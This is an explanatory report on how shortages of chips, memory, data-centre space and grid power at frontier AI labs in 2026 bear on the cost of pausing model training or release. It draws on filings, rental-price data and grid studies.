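# Compute and energy scarcity at frontier AI labs, and its effect on their willingness to pause

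## What do frontier labs use compute for, and what would a pause stop?

Frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They need compute, meaning chips and time on those chips, to train models and then run them. In 2026 the labs wanted more compute than they could get, and they signed large contracts to secure it. Anthropic alone disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases in November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

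By then some of the same companies were arguing for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and at the end of November he delayed the pretraining of the company's next model by at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A pause here means a deliberate halt or delay in the training, internal use or release of more capable models. It isn't obvious whether a shortage of chips makes a lab more or less willing to pause, and much depends on what the lab uses its machines for. A lab with customers waiting has plenty of other work for the machines that a pause would free, but it also loses more from every machine left idle.

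### FLOP, dollars and gigawatts

Researchers measure compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them a single sum or multiplication. Accountants measure it in dollars, and the people who build data centres measure it in gigawatts of electrical power. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, use a simple formula to get from the first unit to the second:

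*cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

The chip-hours a training run needs are its total FLOP divided by the number of operations each chip performs in an hour. That number is the chip's peak operations per second, times 3,600, times its utilisation, the share of peak speed it reaches in practice. A run of 10^26 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, which peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, needs about 112 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $225 million. At 10% utilisation the same run costs about $560 million, so a FLOP count alone is a poor guide to cost.

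A one-gigawatt data centre built around Vera Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 system, would hold about 3,557 racks, according to Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles many AI servers. Mujtaba reports his estimate in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 72 Rubin chips in each rack, so one gigawatt is enough for roughly 256,000 of the newest chips.

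That conversion is rough. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in September 2025 that ten gigawatts meant four to five million chips, which is nearly twice as many per gigawatt (TweakTown, *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs*). Estimates of building costs also vary. Liu's figure was up to $47 billion per gigawatt, while an Investing.com report, *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), gives estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Liu put the yearly electricity bill at $1.3 billion and the yearly depreciation of the hardware at six times that. Switching the machines off would save the electricity bill but would not stop the depreciation.

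Because chips differ so much, Epoch AI converts them all into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an older model. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) equates OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to about 1.7 million H100s. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in each of the two preceding years, while its computing power roughly quadrupled. Gigawatts alone understate the growth because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

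### The uses that compete for the same machines

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks and the lab adjusts it according to how well it does. RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining because much of the work is running the model to produce many attempts to score. Denain and Wu assume markedly lower utilisation for RL than for pretraining.

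Before committing to a large training run, a lab runs smaller experiments, some of which are known as "derisking runs", according to Epoch AI. Labs also generate synthetic training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. They estimate 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The sample is small, the error bars are wide, and the OpenAI figure is two years old, but final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies, which differ considerably in size and business.

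The final training run can use less compute even as total development compute grows. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025.

Running a trained model is called inference. Much of it is for customers, whose demand has grown with the arrival of agents, systems that work through a long task on their own. One prompt can keep an agent running for hours, and an engineer who runs many agents can use more compute in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a Second Thoughts blog essay on the state of AI in mid-2026. The labs' own staff use the models too, sometimes before anyone else can. At the time of that essay, Anthropic's engineers were already using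 a model called Mythos that outsiders could get only for cybersecurity.

The split between research and serving customers differs between labs and years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and development and half for inference. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill for the first half of 2026 on serving customers. Anthropic's research figure includes its internal use of Claude, and nobody outside the company can separate the two. Anthropic described its compute to investors as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and did not disclose how it allocates that compute.

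Training, experiments and serving customers compete for the same chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the size GPT-5 would have reached had OpenAI kept to its old pattern, would have occupied about half of them for three months. He thought this "would be pretty irresponsible" when OpenAI also had customers to serve and experiments to run. A year later, 250,000 such chips would have been about a seventh of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI could by then have spared enough chips for the run, but it was still looking for more compute.

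### From chip to contract

A frontier AI chip begins as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Advanced packaging joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feed it data. The finished chips go into racks in a data centre with cooling and a grid connection, and someone has to finance all of this well before customers pay for it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* points out that two of these companies, Amazon and Google, have invested in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it.

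Anthropic warned investors about late power connections and possible shortages of chips and data-centre equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in any month it mostly has to divide up what it has already ordered. It can rent more at short notice, but at a higher price.

A scarce input is a binding constraint only if it changes what a lab does, so that having more of it would raise output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the main kind of advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Every AI chip needs all three. The designers could probably have bought more logic dies by outbidding makers of phones and other electronics, but the extra dies would have been of little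 use without more memory and packaging. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main bottleneck. That inference is reasonable, but a high share doesn't prove a shortage, because AI chip designers would take most of the supply of a part made mainly for AI chips even in a glut.

### What "short of compute" can mean

Commentators often run together three claims about the shortage that need different evidence.

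The weakest claim about scarcity is that demand exceeds supply. Anthropic told investors that "customer demand exceeds available compute", and there is little reason to doubt it. But a lab can be short of compute even while its supply grows very fast. Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months and finds that demand has grown faster still. If a lab doubles its fleet in a year from 100,000 chips to 200,000, while the work its customers and researchers want done goes from needing 120,000 chips to needing 300,000, its shortage grows from 20,000 chips to 100,000.

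A stronger claim is that AI progress is slower than it would be with more chips. Testing this requires knowing what a lab would have done with the extra chips, which no one can observe directly. A lab might make its customers bear the whole shortage, through usage limits and higher prices, and give its researchers all the compute they asked for. Demand would then exceed supply without slowing research, at least until the lost revenue began to affect it. Or the lab might meet customer demand in full and make its researchers bear the shortage. Second Thoughts says only that the crunch "may" slow progress in capabilities.

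The shortage doesn't support the claim that AI progress has stopped or is about to. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that the leading labs' compute growth may well slow within a few years, as they run out of compute to take over from other users. It does not predict a "wall" even then. Even with flat spending, the number of chips would grow for years, the chips would keep improving, and a lab can train new models on a fixed stock of machines.

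### What a pause can stop

A lab can hold back a pretraining run or its RL, forbid its models to use tools (running code, browsing the web or operating other software), or keep a new model from its own staff or the public. In 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining, postponed some launches and the full internal deployment of an advanced model, and planned to try a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*, which relays Anadolu Agency's reporting. Smaller-scale research continued throughout.

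These measures touch different machines. Imagine a lab with one gigawatt, or about 250,000 new chips. Half serve customers, as at OpenAI in 2025. The final pretraining run takes a tenth of the year's research compute but squeezes it into three months, so for those months it occupies 50,000 chips. Let RL have 20,000, experiments 35,000 and internal use 20,000. (These last three numbers are invented.)

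| The lab pauses | Chips it frees | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 50,000, for three months | RL on existing models, experiments, all inference |
| RL | 20,000 | Pretraining, other experiments, all inference |
| Tool use by its unreleased models | Up to 40,000, from RL and internal use | Pretraining, and service to customers with older models |
| Internal use | 20,000 | All training, with staff working more slowly |
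| Public release | None | Everything; older models keep the customer-facing chips busy |

Of these measures, delaying pretraining frees the most chips, but only if a run was due. In the nine months of the year when no run is due, a delay would free none. Pausing a release would reduce the lab's sales without affecting its research, and the lab could keep using the unreleased model to build the next one. None of these measures stops the experiments, which account for a good part of research spending on Denain and Wu's figures.

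What a pause would stop also depends on who pauses. One lab can act alone, as Anthropic did, several can agree to act together, or a law can bind every lab within its reach. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between labs are "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. (He speaks of "pacing" the frontier and says he does not mean halting training.) Under the legal framework he proposed in November, regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial releases, Mathur writes. OpenAI's leaders responded within hours with a different idea, flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system may become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Such a cap would apply to a model's abilities, so one can't tell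 in advance which chips it would free.

If the imaginary lab pauses alone, it can use its 50,000 chips to serve its waiting customers while its rivals keep training. If a law stops pretraining at every lab at once, no rival gets ahead, but all the labs have to find other uses for their spare chips in the same month.

The first question is whether scarce compute holds labs back, so that a lab with more chips or power would build more capable models sooner. If it does, the second question is whether scarcity makes a pause more expensive, because every idle chip and lost week costs more, or less expensive, because customers are ready to pay for the compute that the pause frees.

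## How short of chips and data-centre capacity are the labs?

Anthropic gives the fullest account of a lab's shortage in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. The company wrote that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware. In September its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, had said that finding enough computing power was "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", The Indian Express reports.

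American law lets shareholders sue over false statements in a prospectus, so this claim deserves more trust than one made in an interview. But it also makes Anthropic look good, because potential investors would much rather hear that customers are queuing than that chips are idle. The company's response to its shortage is better evidence.

After its coding tool, Claude Code, became a hit in 2025, Anthropic limited free use of its products and raised some prices. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that in late March 2026 the company changed its limits on usage per session and temporarily offered double usage outside peak hours. The offer suggests that the shortage was worst at peak times and that Anthropic had some spare capacity at others. Over the 90 days to 8 April, the API that connects other companies' software to Claude worked 98.95% of the time, compared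 with the 99.99% typical of established cloud companies, which means it was down for nearly 23 hours instead of 13 minutes. Outages can come from bad engineering as well as from a lack of chips, but according to Second Thoughts, botched attempts to free up computing capacity made Claude Code worse on at least three occasions.

Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts of computing power in 2026 and aimed to double that in 2027, two people who knew its plans told reporters. To get there, it began considering data centres of 200 megawatts, smaller than it had originally wanted, and later accepted 50. By September both Anthropic and OpenAI were asking about existing buildings with 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*. Supplying 3.5 gigawatts would take more than a hundred such buildings. Training a large model needs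 thousands of chips wired closely together, but inference can run at many scattered sites, so a lab looking for 30-megawatt buildings is probably short of machines to serve its customers.

Anthropic has been short of computing capacity since at least January 2025, when Amodei said at Davos that the company was struggling to meet demand for Claude. He also said it might have more than a million chips by 2026, the Russian technology site Ferra.ru reported in *Вычислительные мощности не справляются со спросом на ИИ* (2025). A fleet of 3.5 gigawatts would hold about 900,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, or more of the lower-power chips that Anthropic also rents from Amazon and Google. Anthropic probably did reach a million chips, but the shortage continued.

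### The other labs

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in spring 2026 that the company was having to choose which projects to shelve because it lacked compute. OpenAI closed Sora, its video app, partly to move the compute to coding and business products. The Decoder reports that traffic through OpenAI's developer interface had grown over the preceding six months from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens per minute (tokens are the fragments of text a model reads and writes). In September an unnamed person told the *New York Times* that OpenAI still felt very short of compute, according to 鲍 and 张's article on a Chinese financial news site, *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*.

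OpenAI has ordered many times the 1.9 gigawatts it had at the end of 2025. It contracted for 6 gigawatts from Oracle, most of it still under development in September, and for 2 gigawatts of Amazon's own chips. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). In November the neocloud TensorWave agreed to supply another 457 megawatts over six years (Dina 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke in August of 12 gigawatts of OpenAI infrastructure by 2030. Adding these figures together could count some capacity twice, because the chips in one announcement may go into the buildings in another. Second Thoughts cites an estimate that OpenAI has about twice as much contracted future capacity as Anthropic, so OpenAI's shortage may ease sooner if the sites open on time.

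Google's public statements about shortages concern its cloud customers. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors in February 2025 that the cloud business had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity. This doesn't show that researchers at Google DeepMind were short of computing capacity. Google publishes no gigawatt total for its AI chips, but Second Thoughts estimates that Google's stock is almost as large as Microsoft's and Amazon's combined.

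Meta planned to open its first one-gigawatt training cluster in 2026. It also rents capacity under a five-year, $12 billion contract with the neocloud Nebius, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV vs IREN vs NBIS*. Meta presumably rents because it wants capacity sooner than it can build it.

xAI is the exception. Elon Musk's lab, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, built two giant data centres called Colossus 1 and 2 in record time, and then had so little use for the first that it handed it to Anthropic. In October Musk told investors that would-be tenants had "hounded" SpaceX to rent out more of its compute. At least one of the five labs, then, had chips to spare while others were turning customers away. What xAI lacked was customers.

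### Logic, packaging and memory

TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the logic dies for frontier AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. It can't add factories quickly. Its first Arizona plant, begun in 2021, reached volume production in late 2024. According to Epoch AI's figures, chip designers still had room to buy more logic dies in 2025. By spring 2026 they had less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* lists TSMC's 3-nanometre process, N3, among the tight supplies. Nvidia's Rubin and many phone processors use N3, so AI companies now have to outbid Apple and others for some of the same production lines.

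TSMC also does most of the packaging, using a method called CoWoS that places the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a slice of silicon with very fine wiring. Contractors such as ASE and Amkor do some of it. Packaging is the most likely of the three to catch up with demand, because a packaging line is simpler than a chip factory and TSMC set out to double its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. SemiAnalysis's spring list of shortages doesn't include packaging, although the list wasn't meant to be complete.

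Three companies make high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. They build it by stacking dies of DRAM, the working memory in computers. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of it uses about three times as much silicon wafer as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so a manufacturer that makes more of it has to make much less memory for laptops and phones. One analyst forecasts that AI will use most of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026 and 69% in 2027, according to Second Thoughts. That would leave little capacity to convert, so new supply would have to come from new factories. Micron broke ground on one in Idaho in 2022 and expected its first output in 2027.

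SK Hynix has forecast a memory shortage through 2030. It profits when customers believe this, because worried customers sign early and pay more. Micron's managers won't say when supply and demand will balance, but they have already contracted more than 75% of deliveries for fiscal 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

Rising prices support the memory makers' claim that memory is scarce. In the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common kinds of DRAM were heading for four and five times their level of a year before, according to SemiAnalysis. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast that server DRAM prices would rise another 13–18% in the third quarter and keep rising through the second half of 2027, according to Akash Network, a marketplace for rented compute. Morgan Stanley put a rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system at about $7.8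 million, nearly twice the price of the previous generation, with memory content up by about 435%. These are analysts' estimates relayed by a vendor, but Micron's own accounts also point to rising prices, because its revenue grew by 379% in its fourth fiscal quarter, faster than anyone can build factories.

Huang said in late summer that Nvidia's supply chain could meet about 70% of demand. That is a seller's estimate, and buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that several chipmakers were planning their output around purchases by OpenAI, Anthropic and a few other labs, and might be counting on the same orders. He still thought that supply lagged demand in the short term. If he is right, chipmakers' combined orders exaggerate the shortage, and some of the new factories may have fewer customers than their owners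 expect.

### Chip rents through 2026

Older chips normally get cheaper to rent each year because newer ones do the same work for less money. If compute is scarce, rents for old chips hold steady or rise because buyers rent whatever chips are available.

Rents for Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022, at first fell as normal. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025), a blog post for a data-centre services company, reports a drop from $8 an hour to around $3 by December 2025. By then, prices for one-year contracts were already rising. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 market participants about these contracts, found that the H100 price rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. Chips to rent on demand had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that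 by October 2026 rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, a later model, and by 120% for the newer B200, citing figures from the data firm Ornn via the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

SemiAnalysis helps labs find chips to rent, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so neither is a neutral observer. But Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, a cloud company, raised its list prices for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from 1 October, which it wouldn't have done if it had idle machines.

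Demand from the labs explains only part of the rise. According to SemiAnalysis, when memory became expensive, server makers raised their prices by more than their own costs had gone up, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new clusters in response. The memory shortage therefore led to a shortage of chips to rent. The labs worsened that shortage by renewing their contracts for old H100s, which kept those machines from returning to the market.

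| Date | Chip and type of price | Dollars per chip-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | 1.70 | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | 2.35 | SemiAnalysis |
| August 2026 | H100, median on-demand rate | 3.38 | Akash Network |
| November 2025 | B300, Liquid Compute index | 4.55 | Bloomberg |
| End of October 2026 | B300, Liquid Compute index | 7.72 | Bloomberg |
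| November 2026 | B300, Liquid Compute index | 7.19 | Bloomberg |

These figures show the direction of prices more reliably than their level. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions but was advertised at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). For the B300, the newest chip in the table, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 at the end of November, about 50% more than the last B300 price given above.

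The B300's rent began to slip in October and fell another 7% in November after Washington tightened its export rules, according to Bloomberg's *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, published in The Business Times. Cloud companies in Asia had counted on renting machines to Chinese firms, and they tried to offer the capacity to Americans instead. Later that month, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". Five weeks after Musk's remark about being hounded, SpaceX cut the rent on its newest Nvidia chips by as much as 35%, according to a SemiAnalysis note cited in *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026), a personal newsletter.

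Rents for chips already running fell, which suggests that working capacity had become easier to find. The unsold servers alone don't prove this, because servers would also pile up if there were too few buildings with power, but in that case rents would have stayed high. The export rule explains part of the fall in rents, since it took customers away from existing machines without adding any chips to the world's stock. It can't explain the fall in October, before the rule. The labs' own pauses may have contributed.

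Even after its rental price fell, the B300 cost 58% more to rent than a year earlier. Compute was easier to get in late November than in September, but still much scarcer than in late 2025. The rental indices track smaller and shorter deals than the labs usually make. Labs mostly sign four- to five-year contracts for blocks of 50 megawatts or more, each with room for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A frontier lab can't replace one large cluster with a few spare racks in Singapore, but it could use them to serve customers, which is what the labs wanted their small sites for.

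### Backlogs and late deliveries

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about $104 billion of unfilled orders at the end of June and $133 billion a quarter later. Scarce capacity could explain this growth, because it makes customers order earlier and wait longer. But a backlog also grows when customers sign longer contracts, and much of this one is for data centres that don't exist yet. Martina Raveni, an analyst at GlobalData, points out that neoclouds must borrow most of the money to build them. She warns in IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) that the companies may never deliver some of these orders if lenders pull back.

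Late deliveries are better evidence of a physical limit. Nebius lowered its 2026 revenue forecast because sites were behind schedule, and it delayed some capacity until the second quarter of 2027. One of its landlords in New Jersey had wound down temporary power sooner than expected. IREN, a smaller neocloud, moved a revenue target from the end of the year to January and warned that it could slip to late February, partly because Microsoft had asked for a network upgrade. A lack of chips was not the main problem in either case. Broadcom, which is making a chip to OpenAI's design, also says that when that capacity comes into use will depend on land, power and finished buildings. Labour can be short too. In upstate New York, one of Anthropic's data-centre builders had to compete with the Buffalo Bills' football stadium for electricians.

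### Excess demand at what price?

The supply of compute is growing very fast. Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $96.2 billion in the summer of 2026 and $107.6 billion in the autumn, about twice the figure a year earlier. Some of that growth comes from higher prices, but chips are also improving. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that their performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. If spending doubles and performance per dollar rises by half, buyers get about three times as much compute. This roughly agrees with Second Thoughts' seven-month doubling time, or slightly more than tripling each year.

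The labs also get more work out of each chip. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5, through a mix of lower prices and better efficiency. If efficiency accounted for the whole reduction, the same machines could handle two-thirds more tasks. The true gain was smaller because part of the reduction came from lower prices, but it required no new data centres.

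That price cut raises doubt about whether the queue shows a shortage of chips, because any seller that sets its price too low will report excess demand, however many chips it owns. Suppose a lab can serve 100 units of work a day, and its customers want 150 units at $1 each but only 100 at $1.40. At $1, the lab can truthfully report that demand exceeds supply by half, but it could end the shortage immediately by charging $1.40.

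Anthropic lowered its prices while it was telling investors that it couldn't meet demand. Tom's Hardware calculated that it already kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, so its costs didn't dictate its prices. Holding prices down can be sensible in that position, because customers who leave for OpenAI may not come back and a more efficient model frees some capacity. But the size of Anthropic's shortage depends on its pricing as well as its supply of chips.

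The revenue another chip would bring in is a better measure of scarcity. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. That is an average over all its machines, including those used for research, and the next chip might earn less. But when demand exceeded its capacity, the company bought short-term compute at a higher price, and it paid extra to bring travelling electricians to New York. It had no need to spend that money if it only wanted to look popular, so the shortage is real. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how large the shortage would be if the company charged as much as its customers would pay.

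### Owning and renting

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres. When chips are short, it can decide whether search, cloud customers or Google DeepMind gets them first. Anthropic and OpenAI have to ask other companies for capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly treat Anthropic as a competitor when it requests capacity from them, according to RTTNews (2026), which cites reports on a leaked draft of the prospectus.

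Google owns its chips but still faces the manufacturing bottlenecks, because it relies on the same TSMC factories and the same three memory makers. It also has to choose how to use those chips, since a TPU rented to Anthropic can't train Google's own model, Gemini. Google has nonetheless promised Anthropic large amounts of capacity until 2033. It owns part of Anthropic and earns rent from it, so the deal may be good business even if Google's researchers would like more chips. But Google probably wouldn't have rented so much compute to a rival if its own lab had been desperate for it.

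Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to depend less on their cloud providers. Anthropic buys some chips directly from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, buys cooling equipment, and helps design the data centres that other companies build for it. It also rents from former cryptocurrency miners, which already have land and power and can often open a site sooner than Amazon or Microsoft. Broadcom plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chip in its 2027 fiscal year.

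Renting computing capacity is faster than building it, but a lab can lose access to what it rents. SpaceX expected to deliver the last of Anthropic's rented capacity in December 2026. The contract's initial terms end in January and March 2027, after which either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic could cancel if its shortage eased, as could Musk if xAI found a use for the machines.

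## Is electricity the limit?

Late power connections delayed some of the capacity that labs and neoclouds were counting on in 2026, and people in the industry often say that electricity now limits AI. This can mean that a country generates too little over a year, that it has too few power stations for the busiest hours, or that the grid can't deliver enough power to a particular site by a particular date. The grid problem can leave a finished data centre without power even in a country with plenty of electricity.

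### A year's electricity and the busiest hours

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 figure at 485 TWh, an average of 55 gigawatts, and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. AI accounts for only part of this. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025.

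These are small shares of the world's electricity, but they are growing quickly, mostly in a few countries. Data centres will account for less than 10% of the growth in world demand to 2030 but nearly half of the growth in the United States, according to *IEA Report*, ERRA's summary of the agency's 2025 study. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for Epoch AI, that AI uses a few percent of America's electricity, less than lighting does. If the trend continues, American AI sites could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all American industry in 2025.

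That extrapolation doesn't fit well with the IEA's projection, which allows for near-term bottlenecks that a trend line leaves out. Running constantly at full power, 100 gigawatts of American AI sites would use 876 TWh a year, nearly as much as the agency expects all the world's data centres to use. Ostrovsky still thinks the United States will probably generate enough. American power generation hasn't grown for decades, but neither has demand, and real prices have stayed roughly flat.

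The largest sites now approach one gigawatt. Epoch AI put xAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, the most of any operating AI data centre. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* that OpenAI's campus at Abilene, Texas, had reached 618 megawatts by then, with six of its eight buildings delivered. If the last two buildings are the same size as the others, the whole campus would need about 820 megawatts.

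A grid has to meet demand in its busiest hour and keep a reserve for breakdowns. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions to pay power stations to be ready. Its auction for 2028/29 ended 6,831 megawatts short, leaving a reserve of 14.4% against a target of 20%, according to the newsletter article *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (The Energy News Beat). *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a study for SemiAnalysis, forecasts that spare capacity across the American grid will turn negative by 2027.

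SemiAnalysis counts only the capacity that a grid operator can rely on when supply is tightest. A new solar farm adds little to that total because all solar farms stop producing at about the same time. A four-hour battery helps with shortages of up to four hours, and each additional battery helps less. By this measure, the United States adds about 15 gigawatts a year, while SemiAnalysis expects 21 gigawatts of new data centres in 2026 alone. SemiAnalysis sells research on the on-site power industry, which benefits from pessimism about the grid, but PJM's auction also points to a real shortage.

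That shortage lasts for hours at a time, however, so a data centre that can cut its use in those hours needs much less new capacity. Ostrovsky reports that the grid would have 76 gigawatts to spare if data centres cut their yearly consumption by 0.25% by partly shutting down at peaks. For one site, that cut equals 22 hours a year at full power. A Council on Foreign Relations article cites a Duke University report estimating that the grid could supply roughly 100 gigawatts to flexible data centres without new power stations or lines. Ostrovsky adds that operators would already be doing this if it were easy.

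### From request to switch-on

A developer first asks the utility or grid operator for a certain number of megawatts by a certain date. Engineers then study how the new load would change the flow of power and which lines and substations need upgrading. In PJM this takes about two years, according to UA.News' *US grid operator proposes speeding up new connections*. The developer next puts up deposits or bank guarantees, and the utility orders equipment and builds the upgrades. The last step is energization, when the utility switches the site on, often in stages on an agreed schedule.

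Getting equipment can take longer than the studies. Transformers, which change the voltage between the power line and the site, took 24 to 30 months to arrive before the AI boom and now take four or five years, according to NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy*. An OpenAI manager told The Information that they had almost considered assembling their own. A developer who waited for a two-year study to finish before ordering a transformer that takes four years to arrive would need six years in total, so ordering early saves time. The data centre itself takes only two or three years to build (IEA's *Energy demand from AI*).

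Utilities also deliver power later than promised. The SemiAnalysis team describes a typical case in which a utility agrees to supply 500 megawatts in 2027 and later delays the date to 2029 because transformers and high-voltage breakers aren't available sooner. The utility often pays no penalty, while the developer may have signed a take-or-pay contract to fund the power stations that will serve the developer's site.

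New power stations have to wait for grid connections too. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months more recently, according to the magazine Works in Progress. It argues that the United States has a connection problem rather than a general shortage of energy. Since 2020, developers in PJM have also abandoned about 24 gigawatts of projects that already had signed connection agreements, mostly because of permit problems, late equipment or failed financing.

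The queues exaggerate demand. Requests to ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, rose from 438 gigawatts in June 2026 (Walton 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*) to 474 in August. The most Texas has ever used at once is 91 gigawatts, on 22 July (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Thomas Gleeson, the state's chief utility regulator, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", Kern reports. Some developers request power in several places but intend to build in only one. Engineers still have to study the speculative requests, which delays the serious ones.

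It is hard to say how much capacity is late. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts planned in the United States for 2026 faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis, which tracks construction building by building, considers such headlines overblown. Their totals differ so much that the two groups probably count different projects, and the industry could build a record amount even if many sites open late.

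### Ways round the queue

The most popular alternative to the grid is burning gas on site. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Bigger projects take longer, but developers of on-site plants mostly aim to start in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections routinely slip towards 2030. The most efficient gas plants take four to six years to plan and build, so data-centre companies buy smaller engines and fuel cells instead. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, gives timelines of two to five years for gas turbines and engines, and five to ten for new nuclear plants and long transmission lines. SemiAnalysis expects on-site plants to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028.

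The main extra cost of an isolated site is spare generating capacity, because it can't draw on hundreds of other power stations, as a grid can, when one breaks down. AI companies have reduced this cost by tolerating more downtime. Meta aims to run many of its own AI data centres 99% of the time, which allows 88 hours of outages a year, and builds them without backup generators. Backup for a full gigawatt would cost about $1 billion, or roughly 2% of Foxconn's estimate for building the site. Generating power on site can also harm people nearby. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed turbines at Colossus 1.

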